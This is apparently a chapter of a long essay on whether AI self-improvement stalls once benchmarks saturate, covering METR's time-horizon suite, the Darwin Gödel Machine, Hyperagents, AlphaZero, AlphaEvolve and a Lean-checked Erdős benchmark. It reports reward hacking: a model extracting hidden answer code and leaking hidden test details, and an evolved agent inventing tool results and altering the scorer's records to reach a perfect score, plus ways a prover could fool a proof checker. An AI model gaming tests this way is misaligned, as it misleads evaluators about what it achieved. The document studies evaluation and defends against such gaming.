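### METR's task suite

METR tried to build a test that would not need replacing so often. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that each new benchmark used to have its own scale, so nobody could draw a long-term trend across the results. METR instead measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) applied this measure to 170 software and research tasks, the shortest of which take a person about a second.

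Among the longest were seven research problems from Wijk, Lin and colleagues, in *RE-Bench*, who had 61 experts make 71 attempts of eight hours each. METR then fits a curve to each model's results, which can be written as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

where t is the time a person needs for the task and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is h, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time.

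To estimate a model's time horizon, h, METR needs tasks that the model fails. Suppose that β is 1 and the longest tasks take eight hours. A model with a horizon of 50 hours would pass 86% of them, and a model with a horizon of 100 hours would pass 93%. METR's enlarged suite, released in January 2026, had 228 tasks, of which 31 took eight hours or more. On 31 eight-hour tasks, the model with the 100-hour horizon would pass about two more than the other, a difference that could easily come from the choice of tasks. METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest.

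Enlarging the suite also changed earlier results. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while one GPT-4 version's fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new mix of tasks and to random variation. So the scale depends on which tasks are in the suite, even though its unit is always human time.

METR described the larger suite as "now nearly saturated" in its *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that this uncertainty made it impossible to tell whether progress had accelerated. On 8 May METR warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

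In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and its estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored cheating. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to leak information about the hidden tests. METR caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. The estimated horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule; 71 hours if those attempts are discarded, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours; and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

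METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, but had to rely on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

### Progress after the tests ran out

All of these tests support the premise that a fixed test eventually stops separating better systems from worse ones. They also suggest that this happens well below the maximum score, because errors, leaked answers and a shortage of hard tasks make the test uninformative first. Scores got close to 100% only on FrontierMath, after Epoch had repaired it.

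AI progress continued, however. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI had already given up on SWE-bench Verified by March. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's version of Epoch's capability index. Epoch's own estimate for frontier models since late 2024 is 14 points a year. According to The Indian Express, METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress at Anthropic.

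This rules out a crude version of the ceiling argument, in which AI stops improving when the well-known benchmarks are exhausted. It is much weaker evidence about a closed self-improvement loop. FrontierMath and METR's suite exist mainly to show outsiders how capable a model is, and AI companies also have internal tests that their staff can change at any time. Staff also provide much of the research direction. OpenAI's researchers told the company that the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra came mostly from people.

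The ceiling argument assumes that the test stays fixed. In each of these cases, people noticed that the test had stopped working and repaired it or looked for another, so the argument would predict continued progress. A real trial would require running a self-improvement loop against an exhausted test without human intervention, and AI companies have no commercial reason to do that with their best models.

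Progress may also have slowed in areas where nobody had a good test. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability have accelerated since 2024, but cautions that this may not hold for work that is hard to verify. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that automatic scoring excludes much of the judgement that real work requires. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

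OpenAI's breakdown by type of work only partly fits this explanation. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. A program can check much of that code, so the lack of a scorer is probably not the only thing limiting the agents there. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved, which makes any trend in these figures harder to interpret.

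### Whether people can keep writing harder tests

If people have to keep replacing the tests, it matters how quickly they can do it. SWE-bench Verified lasted 18 months and SWE-bench Pro lasted ten. METR (2025) was already building longer tasks in the autumn of 2025, but did not publish its main update until 20 November 2026. If time horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in the year or so that took. In the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe these capabilities as increasingly hard to measure.

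People who work on these tests have also underestimated how quickly models would outgrow them. Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with only a one-in-five chance of exceeding 40. Less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she called her forecasts for software "much too conservative". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that by November METR's new suite showed GPT-6 Astra completing tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

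At that rate, models would be able to do tasks that take a person a working month about seven months from now. A suite meant to last two years would need tasks that take a person roughly two years. Extrapolating that far is risky, but the human work needed for testing grows quickly even over shorter periods. The 71 expert attempts for RE-Bench took at most 568 hours, and the same number of attempts at week-long tasks would take about 2,800. METR already relies on estimated times for most of its long tasks, and will probably have to do so more often. It may still be able to write tasks that models fail after it becomes impractical to measure how long those tasks take people.

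AI can take over some of this work. Epoch and OpenAI both used models to find faulty problems, and OpenAI says flaws are much easier to detect than they were a short time ago. Building a new test seems harder. iXBT reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at only 29% of tasks that involved creating environments for training or evaluation.

METR's new suite includes a more direct trial, in which models had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff found none of them useful. Being useful to researchers is a higher standard than the one in EvalResearchBench, where agents only had to rank models in the same order as existing benchmarks do. A self-improvement loop that has exhausted its test would have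 no such benchmark to copy.

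## The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents: improvement against a fixed benchmark

AI companies have little reason to let their best models keep improving against a test that nobody repairs, but researchers have done this with older models. The best-known case is the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent that rewrites its own harness and tries each new version on a fixed set of programming tasks. The DGM is named partly after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but it uses a benchmark score where that design required a proof. "Darwin" refers to evolution, because many versions of the agent survive side by side and keep producing descendants.

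Hyperagents, a 2026 successor to the DGM, can also rewrite the procedure that proposes the changes. If that procedure was limiting the DGM, Hyperagents should improve much more on the same kind of test.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The DGM starts from one deliberately simple agent. Its language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), stays frozen, so only the harness can change. At first, the harness gives the model one tool that runs commands and another that can only show or overwrite whole files.

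Each new version goes into an archive if its code runs and it can still edit other code, even if it scores lower than its parent. A loop that keeps only its best version can get stuck, because some changes pay off only after a later change builds on them. In the DGM's main run, two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their own parents. The archive therefore weakens the premise that a loop accumulates only changes that a test shows to be better, although scores still determine which versions the loop builds on most often.

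In each round, the program picks a parent from the archive at random, with odds that depend on the agent's score and on how many children it already has. The weight of an agent is:

w = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−10(α − 0.5)</sup>) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks it solved and n is the number of its children that can edit code. Dividing each weight by the total gives a probability. A childless agent that solves 50% of its tasks has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent that solves 20%. Once the stronger agent has nine working children, the two are about equally likely to be picked, so the search keeps returning to neglected branches.

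OpenAI's o1 model then looks for a weakness in the parent. It receives the parent's code, the log of a failed attempt at one task, the fix the parent wrote, and the hidden tests with their results. It must propose one improvement that would help with any codebase and write it up as a feature request. Zhang and colleagues describe this as the agent analysing its own logs, but a separate, unchanging model does the analysis. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) criticises systems of this kind for basing each edit on one agent's single attempt at one task.

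o1 is shown the hidden tests, so it could cheat by passing the answers on to the next version. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of this.

The parent carries out the request on its own code, as it would for any other software project. One change gave the agent an editing command that replaces a single passage of text instead of the whole file. Other changes made it attempt a task several times and use a model to choose the best solution.

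The new version then takes the benchmark in stages, because 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350 to run. It first attempts ten tasks, to check whether it can edit code at all. If it can, it attempts 50 more. If it solves over 40% of those 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive, it attempts another 140, for a total of 200. The 60 tasks that most versions faced came from only two Python projects, 35 from the web framework Django and 25 from the documentation tool Sphinx.

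The DGM can rewrite its prompts, tools and control flow, but it cannot change the model's weights, the diagnosis by o1, the benchmark and its scorer, or the rules for filling the archive and choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues left these search rules fixed because they lacked the computing power to let the rules evolve too.

The rule for choosing parents also imposes a ceiling. An agent that solves 99% of its tasks fails a fifth as often as one that solves 95%, but if both have the same number of children, it is only 0.4% more likely to become a parent. An agent that solves every task cannot become a parent.

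### Results over 80 iterations

The main run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. It went through 80 iterations, each producing one new version, and about half of them could still edit code. The best score on SWE-bench tasks rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. That matched the best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced, but fell short of the best commercial agents.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the DGM on Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in six languages. OpenAI's o3-mini solved the tasks, while Claude still changed the harness. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the tasks used for selection, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about the same on both, so the final agent probably did seven points better on the selection tasks partly by luck and partly because it had been fitted to them.

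These results are from 2025 and used models that are now well out of date. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a later system, by Liu and colleagues, that reached 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 93.3% on Polyglot. That system used a newer model, so the comparison doesn't show whether its search method was better. Its Polyglot score leaves little room for improvement on that benchmark.

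To find out which parts of the DGM mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran it again with parts removed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (selection tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive: always edits the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Fixed improver: the starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Greedy: always edits the best version so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
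| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |

Without the archive, the DGM made almost no progress because one bad edit weakened every later version. With the archive but a fixed improver, the SWE-bench score rose 19 points, compared with 30 for the full DGM, so most of the gain did not require the improver to improve itself.

The other 11 points suggest that a better coding agent also makes better edits to itself. The share of new versions that could still edit code, 51.3% in the full DGM and 32.5% with the fixed improver, suggests the same. But the full DGM cost more than twice as much to run on SWE-bench as the version with the fixed improver, which cost about $10,000, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computing. On Polyglot, at least, the full DGM's result is fairly stable, with three runs averaging 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

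### Transfer to other tasks and models

Zhang and colleagues tested the best agent from each run on the other benchmark, which had not been used to develop it. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, where the starting agent had scored 20.0%.

Zhang and colleagues treat both results as evidence of general skill, but the gains differ greatly in size. Evolving on SWE-bench improved the agent's Polyglot score almost 90% as much as evolving on Polyglot did, while evolving on Polyglot improved its SWE-bench score 15% as much as evolving there directly. If the agent took the 200-task version of SWE-bench both before and after evolving, the second gain amounts to nine tasks, which could be chance. Polyglot exercises mostly involve writing one file from scratch, so they may give little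 reward for the skills needed to find a bug in a large codebase.

The Polyglot result for the agent evolved on SWE-bench weakens one reading of premise 4, which says that a loop doesn't accumulate improvements its test can't detect. Selecting on bug reports from a few Python projects produced an agent that was better at exercises in C++ and Rust, which SWE-bench doesn't test. However, the changes responsible, such as a more precise editing tool, also raised the SWE-bench score, so the test could detect them. The experiment doesn't show what happens when a change helps only with work outside the test. It also doesn't show whether general skill would keep growing once the SWE-bench score stopped rising, because the run ended at 50%, far from the maximum. Both benchmarks also consist of programming tasks with automatic tests.

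The changes transferred less reliably between models. On SWE-bench, the evolved harness worked even better with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 59.5% with it and 19.0% with the starting harness. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the harness evolved for o3-mini raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score only from 32.0% to 33.3%. Claude scored higher with the starting harness than o3-mini did after 80 rounds of self-improvement (30.7%). Many of the changes probably worked around weaknesses of o3-mini that Claude did not share.

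This suggests that the benchmark wasn't what limited the DGM at this stage, since its score was still well below the maximum. Zhang and colleagues say the system is inherently limited by its underlying model, and the jump to 59.5% with a better model supports their claim.

### Whether a better coder is a better improver

The DGM measures how many coding tasks an agent solves, not how good the agent is at improving itself. This method relies on what Zhang and colleagues call a key assumption, that agents that solve more coding tasks are also better at improving themselves. They justify it by pointing out that an agent editing its own harness is doing a coding task.

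That is plausible for the mechanical part of the job. An agent that breaks fewer files when it fixes bugs should also break fewer files when it edits itself. But improving an agent also involves working out why it failed and which change would help most, and bug fixing gives only limited practice at diagnosing AI agents. In the DGM, o1 does most of the diagnosis, and the evolving agent only has to implement the changes o1 proposes. This makes the assumption safer, but it also means that the diagnosis never improves.

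An agent that scores well on a benchmark can still produce weak descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes this as a mismatch between benchmark performance and potential for self-improvement, and credits another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, with addressing it. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) explains that this system chooses which agent to build on by the performance of the agent and all its descendants. That performance is still measured by benchmark scores, so the system improves the choice of parent but doesn't change how improvement is defined.

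As a more radical remedy, Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the set of tasks evolve along with the agent, so that self-improvement no longer depends on a single objective. They did not try this with the DGM.

### A perfect score without the intended behaviour

A separate experiment shows what the DGM does when its scorer is flawed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes made up results from tools it had never run, such as a report that every test had passed. Zhang and colleagues used the DGM to evolve an agent that would stop doing this. They scored each version on three SWE-bench tasks, with a maximum score of 2, and ran the loop for 150 iterations.

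One version scored 1.67 legitimately. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes, but it still invented tool results. It had violated its instructions by altering the records the scorer relied on, so the scorer could no longer detect the invented results.

This was the best agent in the archive by the loop's only measure. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the code was visible. The agent could still cheat with the code hidden because it controlled some of the evidence that the scorer used. Software tests are harder to fool this way if they run where the agent cannot interfere with them, which may be why Zhang and colleagues noticed no similar case in the main experiments.

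### Hyperagents: making the improver editable

Outside programming, an agent can get better at a task without getting better at improving itself. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes poetry. Learning to write better poems would not help it edit its own code.

*Hyperagents* distinguishes a task agent, which does the work, from a meta agent, which modifies agents. If people write the meta agent and it never changes, its design limits which improvements the system can find. Adding another agent to improve the meta agent doesn't solve the problem, because that agent would also be fixed. A hyperagent avoids this by putting the task agent and the meta agent into one program and letting the meta agent edit all of it, including itself.

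The starting program is very simple. Its task agent makes a single call to a language model, and its meta agent is instructed to modify any part of the code. The meta agent has access to earlier versions, their results and the number of iterations left, but it must work out everything else, including how to diagnose a failure. The archive works as it does in the DGM, so the system is called DGM-Hyperagents, or DGM-H.

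Over many iterations, the meta agents built tools for their own use. They wrote code to track scores across versions and kept a memory file of what had worked. In one run, the system was learning to predict whether a conference would accept a paper. According to its notes, version 55 was the most accurate but too harsh, and version 66 had overcorrected and accepted 94% of papers. The next version received stricter criteria. The DGM has no equivalent, because o1 diagnoses each failure from scratch.

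### Results in coding, paper review and robotics

Zhang and colleagues tested hyperagents on Polyglot with the same models and number of iterations (80) as the DGM. The median score over five runs rose from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark, and from 14% to 34% on the tasks used for selection. The DGM had reached 30.7% and 38%, respectively. Making the improver editable therefore did not raise programming scores above the DGM's, but the system did about as well without a diagnosis step that people had designed for code.

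The gains look much larger in other fields. In paper review, an agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a leading conference accepted or rejected it. The median score on 100 held-out papers rose from 0.0 to 0.710 after 100 iterations (95% confidence interval 0.590 to 0.750). But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the starting agent scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format. One intermediate version that accepted 99% of papers was right 49% of the time, which suggests that the conferences had accepted about half. An agent that guessed at random in the correct format would therefore score about 0.5, so the improvement in judgement is closer to 20 percentage points than to 71.

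Unlike software tests, this scorer compares the agent's decisions with those of past conferences, so an agent with better judgement than the reviewers would lose points wherever it disagreed with them. The outcomes are also public, so the model may have seen some of them in training.

The robotics task was to write a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated robot's movements while it learns. During the run, agents had to write one that would teach a four-legged robot to walk forward. In the held-out test, they had to write one that would teach the robot to raise its body as high as possible. The median score rose from 0.060 to 0.372 (confidence interval 0.355 to 0.436).

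The obvious reward function for this test is the robot's height, which teaches it to stand as tall as it can and scores 0.348. To do better, the robot has to crouch and jump, so the reward function must allow a temporary loss of height. The evolved agents almost always wrote reward functions that produced jumping. Like the DGM's result on Polyglot, this shows that a loop can produce skills that carry over to a task that was never used for selection, although the evidence covers only one robot and two tasks.

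DGM-H clearly beat the original DGM, whose fixed diagnosis step helped little outside programming. When people rewrote that step for the new fields, the DGM scored 0.590 in paper review and 0.348 in robotics. DGM-H's medians were higher, but the differences were not statistically significant. So far, an editable improver has saved people some work but has not clearly outperformed what they can build by hand.

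Removing either the archive or the meta agent's ability to change itself left the median score in paper review at 0.0. In robotics, the scores were 0.116 without the archive and 0.213 with a fixed meta agent.

### Measuring the improver

To measure how good a meta agent is at making improvements, Zhang and colleagues define improvement@k, or imp@k:

imp@k = (score of the best task agent after up to k attempts) − (score of the starting task agent)

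The meta agent stays fixed while it makes its k attempts (50 in the experiments), so the result reflects the skill it already has. Validation tasks determine which new agent is best, and the final scores come from separate test tasks, so lucky selection does little to inflate them.

They applied the measure to a field the hyperagents had not encountered, grading solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. An agent reads each solution and assigns it 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. The agent's score is the share of its grades that match those of human experts. The starting meta agent had a median imp@50 of 0.0, while hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics reached 0.630.

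Zhang and colleagues then transferred the evolved task agent and the evolved meta agent separately. The task agent alone gave an imp@50 of 0.100, and the meta agent alone gave 0.620. This experiment is close to the swap test between earlier and later improvers that Chen and colleagues call for. The result is good evidence that the system got better at improving other agents, though the budgets may not have been equal, because an evolved meta agent can use more model calls in each attempt.

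It is less clear what exactly the meta agent had learned. The starting grader scored zero because it did not produce answers in the required format. In four out of five runs, the original meta agent made 50 attempts and still ended with a gain of 0.01 or less. The evolved meta agents came from runs that included paper review, where the starting reviewer had also scored zero because of its output format. Some of the transferred skill may therefore be a habit of checking output formats. Zhang and colleagues instead emphasise the memory and score tracking, but they base this on reading the code, and the experiment doesn't separate the possible causes.

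A longer comparison is more informative about the ceiling. DGM-H ran for 200 iterations on mathematics grading, with the meta agent free to keep changing. It reached a median of 0.640 when it started from the evolved hyperagents and 0.610 when it started from scratch, a difference that was not statistically significant. Starting from the evolved hyperagents sped up early progress but did not clearly lead to a higher final score.

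Both results are close to ProofAutoGrader's score of 0.670. People built that grader for this benchmark. When Zhang and colleagues gave it to DGM-H as the starting task agent, 200 iterations raised the grader's test score to 0.700. On the full benchmark, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 60.1%, mainly because the new version was better at recognising partly correct solutions.

### The parts that stayed fixed

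Hyperagents expands what the system can edit, but the meta agent still cannot change the test's tasks or scorer, the underlying model or the number of iterations. In the main experiments, it also could not change the rule for choosing parents, which people had revised from the DGM's version. The new rule compares each agent's score with the average of the top three, and lets agents with perfect scores become parents. If the top three all scored 99%, each would be about 25% more likely to be chosen than an agent that scored 95% and had the same number of children. The loop can therefore keep favouring slightly better agents near the top of the scale, as long as the test still gives them different scores.

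In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues let the meta agent rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which at first was random. In every run, it soon arrived at versions of a standard method that balances high scores against neglected options. With these rules, the average test score across paper review and robotics was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the rule written by people, though none of these differences was statistically significant. Here too, the system rediscovered useful methods but did not surpass the human design.

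Zhang and colleagues note that their results come from finite benchmarks, with fixed tasks, frozen models and fixed evaluation, and do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. They report that progress levelled off within a few hundred iterations, and suggest that the fixed tasks and scoring may be the reason.

That explanation fits the ceiling argument, but the evidence doesn't establish it. The frozen model could explain equally well why the scores levelled off well below the maximum. So could disagreement among the people whose judgements serve as correct answers, which would put the highest achievable score below 1.0. Separating these causes would require changing one thing at a time in a run that had levelled off, first using a better model on the same test, then harder or more varied tasks with the original model.

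If the test causes the limit, further changes to the improver will not remove that limit. A meta agent can choose its experiments more cleverly and remember their results, but it still relies on the same scores to tell which of its changes worked. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) groups the DGM, the Huxley-Gödel Machine and Hyperagents together because all three keep their standard of evaluation fixed outside the self-improvement loop.

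Zhang and colleagues propose letting tasks and evaluation change along with the agent, but they kept both fixed, partly to keep runs comparable and partly to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation. The second concern is well founded, because the DGM had already produced an agent that reached a perfect score by tampering with the evidence the scorer used. An agent that could rewrite the scorer could raise its score even more easily.

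## AlphaZero and AlphaEvolve: human-written scorers with no human-level limit

Hyperagents' scores levelled off within a few hundred rounds, possibly because the tasks and the scoring never changed. The scoring in the board game Go doesn't change either, yet AlphaZero, which started with only the rules, became better at it than any human player. AlphaZero is the main counterexample to premise 3, which says that a fixed test stops separating better systems from worse ones past some level of ability. In Go, that level is far above what the people who wrote the rules could reach.

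### How AlphaZero learned

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how DeepMind trained AlphaZero to play chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go without any examples of human play. A neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each legal move and a prediction of the game's result. Before each move, a search program explores possible continuations and uses the network to decide which ones to follow. Because the search looks several moves ahead, it usually picks better moves than the network would alone.

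AlphaZero chooses the moves for both players in this way. At the end of the game, the rules determine the result, z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce this quantity:

l = (z − v)² − π<sup>T</sup> log p + c‖θ‖²

where π is the search's distribution over moves and c is a constant. The first term is small when the network predicts results well, the second when it favours the moves that the search favoured, and the third when the weights are small. A better network strengthens the search, and a stronger search produces better games to learn from. AlphaZero therefore fits the looser definition of RSI, although its training program never changes.

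AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, played each new version against the best one so far and promoted the new version only if it won 55% of the games. AlphaZero dropped this check and always played with its latest weights. This is an exception to premise 1, since no test approves each change before the loop keeps it. But game results still determine the direction of every change, so the loop depends on the scorer as much as before.

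AlphaZero began by playing at random. It overtook the champion shogi program Elmo in less than two hours and the champion chess program Stockfish in four. After eight hours of training in Go, it passed AlphaGo Lee, the program that had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol. These times are short partly because DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, to generate the games AlphaZero trained on. In 100-game matches, the fully trained versions lost no games to Stockfish and eight to Elmo.

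### Why fixed rules can supply harder and harder tasks

How hard a game is depends on the opponent, and AlphaZero's opponent was always its own latest version. Crude mistakes decided the early games. Once AlphaZero stopped making those, it could only win by exploiting subtler ones, so the task became harder without anyone rewriting the rules. A benchmark of 50 bug reports doesn't get harder as the agent improves, because the bugs stay the same.

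Self-play also prevents the score from reaching its maximum, because a player facing an exact copy of itself wins as often as it loses, whether it is a beginner or a champion. For the same reason, the score can't measure progress, so Silver and colleagues had to measure it with games between different players. Self-play can also fail in games where no strategy is best overall. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that only learns to beat its latest version can cycle through the same three moves forever.

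Even in Go or chess, improvement ends at perfect play. Silver and colleagues note that chess experts believe the best play by both sides leads to a draw. If so, two perfect players would draw every game, and the results would provide no training signal.

The signal weakens well before that point. Suppose one program wins three games for every two it loses. With no draws, its advantage reaches two standard errors after about 100 games. If 98% of games are draws, that takes about 5,000. A computer can easily play 5,000 games, so the draws slow improvement more than they limit it.

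The other limit is that AlphaZero's skill is confined to the game it was trained on. DeepMind used the same algorithm for all three games but trained a separate network for each, and a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out. AlphaZero could exceed its designers at Go, but it could not take up a new task on its own. Most useful work also has no opponent and no rule that determines who won.

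### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, uses automatic scoring on problems in mathematics and engineering. The user supplies a simple starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function called `evaluate`, which runs any candidate program and returns one or more numbers, where higher is better (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). For example, if the aim is to find the largest network of points with some property, `evaluate` runs the program to produce a network, checks that it has the property and returns its size.

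In each round, AlphaEvolve builds a prompt from an earlier program in its database, a few others for inspiration, and their scores. One of Google's Gemini models proposes changes to the code. AlphaEvolve applies them, scores the new program and adds it to the database. High-scoring programs are more likely to seed later rounds, but the database also keeps a variety of others, much as the DGM's archive does. Most proposals come from a fast model, and a slower, more capable one occasionally contributes better ideas. The user can save computing by having AlphaEvolve test new programs on easy cases first and run only the promising programs on more demanding cases.

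AlphaEvolve mostly improves programs for its users rather than its own code, although it can revise some of the instructions in its prompts. It becomes part of a self-improvement loop when it improves a program that helps train Gemini.

### Results in mathematics and at Google

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, or grids of numbers, with fewer multiplications. The ordinary method multiplies pairs of numbers 64 times. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that leads to 49 multiplications, and AlphaEvolve reduced this to 48 for complex numbers, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. The scorer mainly counts multiplications. It also rounds the numbers in each candidate to whole or half values, so that a method that is only approximately right doesn't pass.

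Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. One of the new records is an arrangement of 593 spheres that all touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. Many of the solutions that AlphaEvolve only matched are probably the best possible. The maximum score on these problems depends on the mathematics rather than on a limit people chose, and usually nobody knows what it is.

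Google has put several other results to use. A new formula for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centres, which would otherwise go to waste. AlphaEvolve also sped up a matrix multiplication routine used to train Gemini by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the routine took up only about 5% of training time. In a separate project, AlphaEvolve sped up FlashAttention, a routine used in running language models, by 32%.

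The faster training creates a feedback loop, because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini and improved the process that produces future versions of Gemini. Novikov and colleagues call the gains so far "moderate" and say each turn takes months. If every turn took three months and cut training time by another 1%, halving it would take about 17 years. The gains could grow, since AlphaEvolve works better with stronger models and can improve many routines at once. But at 1% every three months, the loop would add only a little to progress that comes mostly from elsewhere.

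People also checked things that the scorers could not. The scorer for FlashAttention compared the new code's output with the original's on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs. Chip designers also checked a change AlphaEvolve made to a circuit in Google's TPUs.

Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automated evaluator, which excludes work that depends on manual experiments. It can use a language model to grade qualities that are hard to measure with code, such as simplicity, but the team has not optimised it for this.

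### What users have reported since 2025

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that engineers regularly use the system to design new TPUs, and that one of its circuit designs is part of the next generation. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for managing a cache (fast temporary storage), when similar work had taken people months. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google chose to publish these successes, so they don't show how often the system fails. Google DeepMind gives no new figure for Gemini's training time.

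*CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that uses the same approach and matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. This suggests that the gains come from combining a capable model with a reliable scorer, and don't depend on anything only Google has.

Users still have to supply the scorer. Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026 (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*), and it tells them to define their own "ground truth" evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent months finding the constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. They had less difficulty solving the problem than stating it precisely enough that a program couldn't satisfy the stated rules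 without doing what they intended.

### Checking an answer and finding one

People can score work they could not do themselves because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone can confirm in seconds that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Checking is most reliably easier when it is mechanical. Language models can be worse at judging answers than at producing them.

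Formal proof checking is the purest case of a scorer with no human-level limit. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, every step of a proof must follow from earlier steps by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks each step. This doesn't require understanding why the proof works or knowing how to find it, so the kernel can check a proof that no living mathematician could have written.

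An AI system under pressure to produce proofs may still try to get around the kernel by proving a statement that only resembles the right one, redefining a term so that the statement becomes trivially true, or tampering with its copy of the software. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) guards against this with a program called Comparator, which compiles each proof on a separate, isolated system, compares its statement with a trusted copy and runs the whole proof through the kernel again. This is designed to rule out the kind of tampering that gave one version of the DGM a perfect score. People still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and its isolation, and make sure that the statement in Lean means what mathematicians intended.

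### A benchmark of unsolved problems

Adamczewski and Bloom used this method to build a benchmark whose answers nobody knew. The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of problems, which Bloom catalogues on a website. For the benchmark, Bloom selected 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and that he considered both difficult and interesting. To solve one, an AI system has to prove or disprove it in Lean.

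In the first run described in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), five models had one attempt at each of 68 problems, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none. Astra solved three more with further attempts and larger budgets. Epoch spent over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per solved problem, although Astra's cheapest successful attempt cost only $47.

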